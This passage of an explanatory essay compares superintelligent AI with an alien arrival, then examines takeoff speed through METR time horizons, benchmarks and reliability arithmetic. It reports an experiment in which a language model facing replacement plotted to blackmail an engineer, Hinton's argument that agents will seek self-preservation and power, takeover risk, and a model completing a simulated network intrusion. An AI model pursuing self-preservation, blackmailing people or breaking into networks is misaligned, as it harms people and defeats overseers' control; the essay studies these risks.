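# Gradual, human-built AI compared with an alien arrival

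## The comparison between AI and arriving aliens

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming or reading medical scans. Some leading AI scientists expect the field to produce superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work, and fear that people could not control it. To convey this fear, they have often compared superintelligence to an alien arrival. They ask the public to imagine learning that a civilization far ahead of ours is on its way to Earth, and argue that since humanity would surely prepare for that, it ought to prepare for superintelligent AI too.

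Known companies build AI, improve it version by version, train it on human writing and sell it to customers who come to rely on it, whereas humans would have no part in making arriving aliens. These differences may make AI safer or more dangerous than the aliens, and they need not all have the same effect. It helps to know who made the comparison and what they wanted to prove before weighing them.

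### From a message to an invasion fleet

In the spring of 2014, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the film *Transcendence*, then in cinemas, as the occasion for a short article about AI. The Huffington Post published it as "Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines", and The Independent published much the same text as "Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence". The four wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, and that they knew of no physical law that stops matter from computing better than a human brain does. They asked whether, if a superior alien civilization sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, we would answer, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on". They thought this was roughly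 what was happening with AI, because hardly anyone outside a handful of non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the risks.

The imaginary message is not hostile. The Huffington Post article described AI as "potentially the best or worst thing to happen to humanity" and, as its title indicates, was aimed at complacency. Hawking's own view of aliens was darker. Livio (2015), in *Intelligent Machines*, recalled that Hawking had warned in 2010 that a more advanced civilization would probably destroy us, judging by humankind's own history. Livio concluded that this warning and Hawking's warnings about AI, taken seriously, could imply that we should neither look for such civilizations nor build superior machines.

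Russell had used the comparison in talks and repeated it in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, where the aliens give thirty to fifty years' notice and humanity replies by email that it is out of the office. He also added a qualification missing from the newspaper article, that people have some say over AI but would have none over aliens. On another occasion he compared developing AI to inviting a superior alien species to come and be our slaves, which he called only roughly right.

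Geoffrey Hinton changed the comparison by describing the aliens as already here. He did much of the early work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for it. In May 2023, as news broke that he was leaving Google, he said in *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023) that it was as if aliens had landed and people had not quite realised it because the aliens speak such good English. Hinton's complaint, unlike Russell's, is that people do not recognise what they are already talking to.

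In *Living with Alien Beings*, a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Hinton returned to this complaint and promised to speculate on why the public is not more scared. He meant in particular to challenge the idea that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are "stochastic parrots" that string words together without understanding them, and the idea that an AI cannot have experiences, emotions or real desires.

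In *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'*, a later podcast episode from Keen On America, the host says Hinton thinks we should be as concerned as if we had seen an alien invasion fleet through a telescope. The arrival is in the future again, as it was in 2014, but the aliens now come to conquer. The host also says people are creating the alien beings "right now", which fits awkwardly with the image of a fleet approaching from elsewhere.

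In July 2025 Hinton appeared by video at a conference session titled *Are we creating alien beings?* The presenter joked about extraterrestrials, but Hinton compared AI to a tiger cub, which is cuddly now but will be a serious worry for its owner once it has grown, according to Digital Watch's transcript of the session (2025). He put the chance that it "devours all of us" in the next twenty years at about 20%, and called all such numbers gut feelings. The tiger cub is a better comparison for AI than an alien fleet, since somebody chose to take the cub in, feeds it, and can watch it grow.

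By October 2026, Hinton was describing AI as both human-made and alien. Fakti's *We are creating alien beings with AI*, a Bulgarian report on his interview with The Guardian, describes his warning that people are creating beings of another species. He complained that the big companies insist on more intelligence and pay too little attention to their systems' other qualities. He now put the chance of human extinction in the coming decades at 10–20%, and argued that uncertainty was no reason to wait because a takeover would leave no second chance. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, dismissed the number as unscientific and called such warnings harmful.

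A month earlier Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a similar warning. He said that superhuman systems are coming, that the people building them fear they could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives tone this down in public. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that he spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from data. Coxon described a threat as large as Hinton's fleet, but he also described its builders, two companies "racing" and "gambling with our lives".

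### The argument, laid out

With the spaceships removed, the 2014 argument comes to something like this:

1. If humanity learned that a far more capable civilization would arrive within a few decades, it ought to start preparing at once.
2. It ought to do so because the newcomers are more capable than we are, we have notice of their coming, we do not know what they will want, and we may be unable to undo a mistake.
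3. All of this holds for superintelligent AI as well.
4. So humanity ought to start preparing for superintelligent AI at once.

The next observation was that humanity was not preparing. The reasoning is sound in form, and the conclusion is modest. It is not a claim that AI will be hostile or that anyone should stop building it.

However, the list should also include the condition that preparation helps. Let *p* be the probability that the newcomers arrive, *d* the amount by which preparation lowers the chance of disaster if they do, *L* the loss in a disaster and *c* what people give up to prepare. Preparation is worthwhile when *p × d × L* is greater than *c*. Against a civilization that can cross interstellar space, *d* may be close to zero. Readers of the 2014 article discussed this point online. One thought that humanity would already be lost in the alien case, but not in the case of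 AI. Another answered that even a tiny expected improvement is a reason to try. The first replied that the improvement still has to outweigh what people give up by trying, since they could spend their remaining decades enjoying themselves instead.

For AI, *d* is plausibly much larger, because the AI in question does not exist yet and people will decide how to make it. If Hinton's 20% were right and preparation lowered it by even one percentage point, that would save 80 million of the eight billion people alive, in expectation. This estimate depends on Hinton's figure, which is a gut feeling and which Huang would reject. Still, this difference between AI and aliens strengthens the argument, because anyone who would prepare for aliens has more reason to prepare for AI.

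The comparison reverses on *p*, because a message from space settles that someone is coming and when, while nobody has a date for superintelligence. The podcast summary that contains the fleet analogy gives a range of five to twenty years. In an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Hinton compares predicting AI to driving in fog. If a hundred yards of fog removes 99% of the light, two hundred yards removes 99.99%, so a driver sees the near tail lights clearly and the farther ones not at all. He thinks the view is fair one or two years ahead and hopeless at ten. This uncertainty is a good reason to slow down, but it is a different reason from a known arrival date.

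The invasion version also replaces "we do not know what they will want" with "they are coming to take over". For AI, that claim needs its own argument, and Hinton offers one about AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser. He told Zhao that agents act in the world, even if only on the internet, where they may buy things with a user's credit card or agree on holiday plans with another agent. To be useful, an agent must be able to set itself subgoals, just as someone who wants to get to America must first get to an airport. Two subgoals, staying in existence and gaining more power, help with almost any goal, and Hinton expects capable agents to work this out without anyone telling them.

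As evidence, he often cites a test in which experimenters let a language model read emails revealing that an engineer was having an affair, and told it that this engineer was about to replace it. The model came up with a plan to blackmail him. Because the experimenters had given the model both the motive and the means, the test proves that such behaviour can occur but gives little idea of how often it would occur in ordinary use. The reasoning about subgoals, however, does not depend on the comparison with an alien fleet.

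### What the picture adds without argument

Someone who imagines an alien fleet will assume several things that the argument's premises neither state nor imply: the arrival is sudden, the minds on board are already fully developed, someone else decided that they would come, the newcomers are outside our economy, and humanity faces them as one side. Each of these may turn out to be partly true of AI, but the people who made the comparison have at times contradicted most of them.

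An alien fleet could appear without warning, but the 2014 article described AI as arriving in stages. It presented self-driving cars, voice assistants and the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as early signs of what was coming. It predicted autonomous weapons in the near term, then economic upheaval, and later the problem of control. It also considered an "explosive" transition possible because machines might repeatedly redesign themselves, an idea it traced to the mathematician Irving Good in 1965. That argument for sudden change needs support from evidence about AI research, and how gradual progress has been so far can be measured.

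The aliens' minds are complete before we meet them. Evolution on another planet has fixed what they want, and no human had any part in it. A language model, by contrast, begins as a network of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Programmers write the code that determines how the network learns, then run enormous amounts of text through it. The network tries to predict the next word, and after each attempt the code adjusts the connection strengths slightly to improve the next prediction. Hinton holds that this task forces something like understanding, since nobody can predict the first word of a good answer without taking in the question. Developers then train the model further using people's feedback on its answers.

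People shape the model, but they do not write its behaviour line by line. In One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), a podcast interview, Hinton compared developers' control over a model to parents' control over a child. With ordinary software, a programmer changes a few lines and the program behaves differently. With a neural network, the developer can choose the examples and the rewards, and then has to see how the model behaves. Hinton thinks developers choose the examples badly, because current models learn from nearly everything on the web, including serial killers' diaries, which nobody would use to teach a child to read. A mind that people raise in this way differs both from an alien mind that arrives fully formed and from a machine built to a specification.

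No one on Earth could decide whether an alien fleet sets out, but companies decide whether to train the next AI model, and governments can decide what to allow. Yet Hinton sees no chance of stopping AI, which brings his view close to the alien comparison. He told One Decision that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, has too many good uses, and that no country could check what the others were developing without access to all their servers. He has also guessed that the field would have lost a week or two without his own contribution. These are serious reasons to doubt that any one person or country could halt AI, but much weaker reasons to think that nobody can affect its speed or character. Hinton himself thinks people can affect it, and he wants countries to work together on training AI that does not want to take over.

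AI companies also differ from alien invaders in that they earn their money from customers. According to NDTV's *Musk Will Get Richer, Many Will Lose Jobs*, Hinton believes the big companies are betting on AI replacing jobs on a massive scale, because that is where the big money is. If he is right, businesses will adopt AI for the ordinary reason that it costs less. The comparison to an alien fleet leaves out both the benefits that make people want AI and the dependence that may follow.

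Finally, in invasion stories the nations of the world drop their quarrels, but Hinton expects AI to bring them together only in part. He told Zhao that no government wants AI to take over or wants new viruses to become easy to make, so he thinks the United States and China will cooperate on those matters. He sees no chance of cooperation on cyber attacks, fake videos and autonomous weapons, where their interests are opposed. He also doesn't expect them to help each other make AI smarter, since each wants to have the smartest. The article in The Independent had already distinguished the short term, when the effects of AI depend on who controls it, from the long term, when they depend on whether anyone can control it. An alien invasion raises only the long-term question.

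### Barnett's objection and the replies

In 2024 Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, objected to most of the analogies used in the debate about AI risk, including the comparison to aliens. He argued that people offer these analogies as illustrations but audiences take them as arguments, and that they establish little beyond the logical possibility of severe misalignment. (A misaligned AI system pursues something other than what its developers and users intend.) An outcome is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, whether its chance is one in two or one in a billion. Yet listeners who picture an alien fleet can come away feeling that they know how AI will behave.

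Barnett also thought that people choose analogies to suit their conclusions. One popular analogy compares AI to a baby chimpanzee, which may tear its owner's face off as an adult even if he raised it with love. Barnett asked why people chose a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever. The chimpanzee shows that a good upbringing can fail, but using it to judge how likely that is requires a reason to think AI is more like a chimpanzee than a dog, and he saw no strong one. In his view, an analogy can count as evidence when it is one of the cases used to estimate a base rate, the frequency with which something happens in a class of similar cases. The estimate must then include all the similar cases, even the harmless ones.

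Nobody has ever met aliens, so there are no past arrivals to use as evidence. In 2010, Hawking used encounters among humans as his class of cases instead, which gave him some data. The dispute is over whether the arrival of an AI system that learned from human writing belongs in that class.

Barnett offered his own expectation as an alternative to the alien comparison, and he called it a picture rather than an argument. He expected AIs to be born into our society, as he put it, and people to shape them deliberately to fill roles that humans fill now. They would speak our languages and share many of our concepts because they learned from our data. They would be everywhere, as assistants, colleagues and even friends, while people inspected them and selected among them. He expected incremental progress rather than the sudden arrival of one all-powerful agent, and much more regulation as AI's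 effects grew. He did not claim that this would end well, only that it would be nothing like an alien arrival.

Several readers replied that he was still reasoning by analogy. They said his picture amounts to future AI being like today's language models, only better, when developers may build the dangerous systems in an entirely different way. Another reader objected to his calling the picture a straightforward extrapolation, arguing that an analogy at least makes clear what someone is reasoning from, whereas an appeal to where the trends plainly lead can hide it.

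Hinton's account of training reveals another weakness in Barnett's picture. Barnett wrote that engineering would determine the behaviour of AIs directly, but what engineers directly determine is the learning procedure. The behaviour results from that procedure and sometimes surprises them.

Other replies defended the use of analogies in general. One critic wrote that AI resembles aliens in some ways and not in others, as is true of any two things people compare. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, for example, even though fields are not made of string. On this view, a comparison should be judged by whether it supports the particular point someone is making with it. Barnett accepted much of this but complained that people objected to analogies unevenly. He met far more resistance when he compared AI to domesticated animals than he thought he would have met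 by comparing it to aliens, even though domesticated animals exist and we know a good deal about them.

The strongest reply concerned ignorance. People who call AIs "aliens" admit that they don't know what AIs will do, and friendly aliens are as easy to imagine as hostile or indifferent ones. On this view, the comparison with today's chatbots is riskier because it comes so naturally. It tempts people to assume that past patterns will continue, for instance that training AI with our present level of understanding is reasonably safe. Barnett answered that most people instead associate the word with creatures that share no history or concepts with us and pursue their own purpose, often extermination, as in a Hollywood film.

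That is a claim about audiences, and he conceded that he could not prove it. But the versions of the comparison differ in what they imply about the visitors' intentions. The 2014 message doesn't specify them, so the defence from ignorance fits it well. The invasion fleet implies that the visitors are hostile, so Barnett's complaint seems right about that version.

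## How fast AI is arriving, by measurement

Barnett imagined people inspecting AIs and choosing among them, which they can do only if AI arrives gradually. "Gradual" can mean three things. Progress is continuous if it makes no large jumps above its earlier trend, slow if people have years to adapt to it, and visible if the public can follow it. If astronomers tracked an alien fleet for thirty years, its approach would be slow and visible but not continuous, because everything would change on the day it landed. Progress can also be continuous but fast. A quantity that doubles every month rises without any jumps, and after a year it is 4,096 times as large.

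AI progress so far has been mostly continuous, but it is much harder to call it slow. The public sees this progress through a few measurements that the best models are outgrowing.

### What would count as a slow takeoff

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, cited by the research group AI Impacts, calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. AI Impacts adds that the criteria for saying a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous.

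*Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, defines a slow takeoff in a way that can be checked against economic statistics. World output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and likewise doubles over eight years before it doubles over two. To double in eight years, output must grow by about 9% a year, compared with 19% for four years and 100% for one. The world economy now grows by roughly 3% a year and so doubles in about 23 years. Even a "slow" takeoff would be far faster than any growth the world economy has known.

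Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build, so somebody will build that version first. It would already be very useful, and might make the economy grow by 50% in a year rather than double. He expected the powerful AI to follow years later, rather than months.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said in a 2021 debate that he mainly expected economic growth of about 5% a year until everybody fell over dead within seconds. He objected to the common description of his view as growth jumping from 3% to 3,000% a year, because he thinks there would never be a year of 3,000% growth. He was happy to argue that the economy would not double over four years before it doubled in one, provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as the one-year doubling.

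Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about what AI does before it becomes extremely powerful. Christiano thinks weaker systems will already have transformed the world. People on Yudkowsky's side think something keeps weaker systems from being nearly as useful. For example, AI may stay well below human level until someone finds a missing insight. Today's economic statistics cannot settle this, because both views are compatible with ordinary growth up to now. Economic output may also give little warning of danger, because an AI system that could hack or build weapons well enough to seize power might do so before it had added much to GDP.

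The word "slow" can mislead. The blog Astral Codex Ten points out that the "slow" curve lies above the "fast" one at every point, because the weaker systems have already sped things up. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead, since readers will predictably take "slow" to mean that powerful AI is far off. Christiano certainly doesn't mean that. According to *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter, Christiano went on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026 to warn that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue.

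Tom Davidson, another researcher, avoids the problem by predicting how long it will take to get from AI that could automate 20% of jobs to AI that could automate all of them. Assuming AI reaches that level this century, he estimated about a 50% chance that the step would take less than three years and a roughly 10% chance that it would take less than three months, though he warned that these numbers were not robust.

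### How METR times AI

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has produced the best-known measurements of AI progress. It estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a computer can check. For most of them it pays skilled professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

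*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *P* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person the time *t*, and *k* controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. It measures how difficult a task the agent can manage. The agent itself usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

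In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The table gives four of these estimates and the value for Claude Opus 4.6 that Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, took from METR's website in April.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
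| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The growth is exponential, but the measured rate depends on the starting date. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The January figures give a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At those rates the horizon would grow by a factor of about 3.6, 7 or 17 in a year.

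Some of this speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. On METR's older set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, and METR thinks it likely that the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the same 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found another distortion. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, tasks hardly get harder for AI as they get longer. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models moved through that easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so progress in those years probably looks faster on the chart than it was.

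A bigger problem is that METR is running out of hard tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, it needs some tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 13 times the bottom, compared with three to four and a half times for every earlier model in the table. David Rein of METR said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The long tasks also have the weakest human data. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. In March METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the January values in the table are a little high. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

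Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's tasks are contrived and its human sample small and biased, so the graph is almost no guide to whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. METR concedes much of the point about tasks. Its workers and agents do not have to coordinate with anyone or guess what a client wants, and a program decides whether they succeeded. But this objection applies mainly to what a 12-hour horizon means for office work, and less to the growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The doubling time could still change if more skilled people did the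 harder tasks, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

On 20 November 2026, METR responded to the shortage of tasks by publishing *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

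### A steady index and a test that jumped

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one score. Epoch estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, and a model's expected result depends on the gap between the two. This lets Epoch compare models that took different tests. When models reach full marks on one benchmark, harder ones can extend the scale.

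The best score on this index has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, by Epoch's estimates. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scores 167, a slightly faster rise. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. The index also roughly agrees with METR's chart. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months.

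Progress seems to have sped up at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR spent 11 weeks there in 2026, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's own version of the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that on public models alone one could see a single step up at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The steeper trend shows when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Naam adds that much of the public gain was Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

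ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, looks like the clearest counterexample to continuous progress. It puts an AI agent into small game-like environments without instructions, and the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People solve all of the environments. In the foundation's results, the best frontier model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. Astra got that score with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day it reached 99.9% with a different harness, which included features from OpenAI for managing what the model keeps in view. Because the two September scores differ by harness, only the 62.7% is comparable with the March score.

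A rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months looks abrupt, partly because percentages exaggerate such jumps. A score stays near zero until a model can do the tasks at all, then climbs quickly. One way to allow for this is to convert each score to odds. The odds of success were about 1 to 200 in March, 0.43 to 1 in July and 1.7 to 1 in September. They rose roughly threefold a month from March to July and nearly as fast from July to September. Three points from two companies' models cannot establish a smooth trend, but they fit one. The speed of the rise would still have been hard to predict in March.

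Lewis (2026) explains in *General capability* why arguments like this are never quite settled. Measuring the size of a leap requires a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. AI capability has no such scale. Benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, but a small increase in score may reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. METR measures in hours, which have meaning outside the test, but Fithian's result shows that equal increases in hours don't always represent equal gains in ability.

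Continuous progress can also surprise forecasters. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning first. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted a time horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their rough estimate for Astra, which came out a few months later, is 15 to 40 minutes, and Astra also nearly exhausted their tasks.

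The broad measures show steep growth that occasionally changes pace, but no leap like the sudden arrival of an alien fleet. This supports Christiano's side, but less than it seems to, because Yudkowsky expects the break at about the point where AI reaches general human ability, and a smooth curve up to that point can't show what happens beyond it.

### From sixteen hours to a month

METR's measurements of time horizons are reliable only up to 16 hours. METR counts a working month as 167 hours, which is 10.4 times as long. If the best models had a 16-hour horizon in May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, their horizon would have to double about 3.4 times to reach a working month.

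| Doubling time | Time needed | Month-long tasks by |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR's trend since 2024) | about 10 months | March 2027 |
| 4 months | 13 to 14 months | mid-2027 |
| 196 days (METR's trend since 2019) | about 22 months | March 2028 |

All three dates fall before the range METR projected in 2025. According to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), METR calculated that a month-long horizon would arrive between late 2028 and early 2031 if the trend continued.

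These dates come from extending a trend whose latest points METR itself calls unreliable. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a span of 3.7 doublings, which is more than the whole distance in the example. A model with a 50% horizon of a month would also fail half the time on month-long, well-specified tasks of the kind METR can test.

Naam thinks METR's whole chart is misleading about real work. From figures that Google and OpenAI have published on their own use of AI, he calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long. Epoch's own experience supports his view. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index, on tasks from Epoch's daily work. None met the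 standard Epoch expects of its employees.

If real work lagged the benchmark by a constant factor of 33, the delay would be about five doublings, or only 20 months at four months each. Naam's case for a slow arrival therefore depends on his other claim, that the gap keeps widening. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts predicted.

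OpenAI's figures look different at lower success rates. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, they went from 13% to 35%. They did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could manage at that success rate at least doubled in seven months. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand to agents, which could move the numbers in either direction. Still, agents seem to be taking on longer work quickly while remaining unreliable on short work, so progress will feel slow to a business that needs 80% or 99% success.

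The safety researchers at CeSIA treat speed and continuity as separate questions in their textbook, and they use jailbreaking to show why speed matters. When people trick today's language models into breaking their rules, developers can patch the hole in the next version, and in a slow takeoff they could keep doing so. In a fast one they might have to close every hole before release, because the system could become too powerful to alter safely afterwards. Ten to 22 months is enough time to release several new versions of a model and patch many holes, but it is very little time to write a law, train inspectors or change what schools teach. On METR's kind of task, the data don't support calling AI's arrival "slow" in the sense of leaving years to adapt. On messier work the record is too short to tell, and how fast businesses adopt AI is a separate question.

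### Who gets to watch

Anyone with a good enough telescope could track an approaching alien fleet, but measuring AI requires access to the models, and most of the best ones belong to companies. METR started in 2023, largely to help the public and policymakers understand the pace of progress, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* It has about 30 people and accepts free computing credits, but no money, from the big AI companies. Its chart of AI progress has become famous outside the field.

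METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some releases. This summer its website had no time horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. MIT Technology Review, as summarized by Newsroom America, says many people misinterpreted the original plot because its measures are complicated. METR explains on its site that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do everybody's job.

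Evidence from inside AI companies depends on what the companies agree to share. Anthropic let METR see test scores of unreleased models and data on how it trains its models, and let METR interview staff, which is more access than outsiders usually get. But the agreement also let Anthropic black out non-public information. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledged that the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

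OpenAI has been more open with numbers, and argues that the law should require AI companies to track and report signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that the company has also published how its models' perplexity has improved over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word during the first, longest stage of training, so lower is better. OpenAI proposed that the industry use it to monitor its pace and asked other developers to publish theirs. A perplexity curve has no ceiling like that of METR's tasks, but outsiders cannot tell from it what a model will be able to do, and they have to trust the company's numbers.

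## How steady progress could still end in a sudden change

Perplexity can fall smoothly for years while something people fear goes from nearly impossible to likely within months, even without a hidden jump in the technology. A small gain in reliability can take an AI from almost always failing at long tasks to mostly succeeding. AI can also speed up the research that improves it, and a company can keep its best models to itself until outsiders see several generations of progress at once.

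### Small gains in reliability, large gains in success

Breaking into a company's network takes many steps, such as finding a way in, stealing a password, reaching a second machine and gaining more rights on it, and failing at any one of them can end the attack. If a task has *n* steps and an AI agent gets each one right with probability *p*, regardless of what happened at the others, it completes the task with probability *p*^*n*. The table applies this to a 32-step task. The last column gives the number of steps the agent could complete in a row half the time.

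| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 32 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | about 7 |
| 95% | 19% | about 14 |
| 98% | 52% | about 34 |
| 99% | 72% | about 69 |

Tests of single steps would show the agent going from good to very good, while tests of the whole task would show it going from almost never finishing to usually finishing. The last column grows smoothly because halving the error rate doubles the number of steps. An agent whose errors halved every four months would have a time horizon that doubled every four months, much like the ones METR measures. The change looks abrupt only on a task of fixed length, but a break-in is such a task.

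The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished it, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. The average rose by six steps, while the share of attempts that finished the attack rose from zero to 30%. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not show how the model would do against a company that was defending its network.

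If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, an agent that finished 30% of the time would have to pass each one about 96.3% of the time. It would complete about 18 steps on average before its first failure. Mythos Preview averaged 22, which suggests that it passed most steps easily and got stuck on a few hard ones, although ten attempts are too few to be sure.

The change can be more abrupt than the formula implies if some steps are harder than others. Suppose an agent never fails at 31 of a task's 32 steps and succeeds 30% of the time at the other one. Its average reliability is 97.8% per step, for which the formula gives a 49% chance of finishing, but its actual chance is 30%. Solving the one hard step would immediately raise that chance to 100%.

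Agents can also recover from errors. For example, one that notices a failed login can try another password. When agents can recover this way, the formula underestimates their chance of success. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect METR's time horizon to grow faster than exponentially for a related reason. An AI that has learned the planning and error correction needed for tasks of several weeks should be able to use the same skills on tasks of several months.

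Repetition helps an attacker too. An agent with a 19% chance of finishing on each attempt has an 88% chance of finishing at least once in ten independent attempts. But real attempts are rarely independent. The agent may fail every time because of the same misunderstanding, and a defender who notices the first attempt may block the rest.

The same arithmetic may explain a result that Paul Christiano cited in Toronto in November 2026. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) describes a Center for AI Safety benchmark of jobs that take a freelancer about ten hours. A year earlier, AI systems did fewer than 2% of them acceptably, and by Christiano's account they now do about 40%. If, for illustration, each job had 32 equal steps, a rise in reliability from about 88% to 97% per step would explain the whole change.

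Measuring how many steps a model completes gives some warning of a sudden change. AISI's testers could see models getting further into the attack before any model finished it, while a count of completed attacks would have stayed at zero until April.

### When AI does the research

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this loop can run through many AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres, and need not be one program rewriting its own code. The loop does not necessarily speed up with each round, and a simple model shows when it would.

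Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software then produces more research, because the same chips can run more AI researchers, or better ones. Let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles whenever the total amount of research ever done doubles. To double software quality once, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). The next doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the last one did, but the researchers now work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

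2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^((1−*r*)/*r*)

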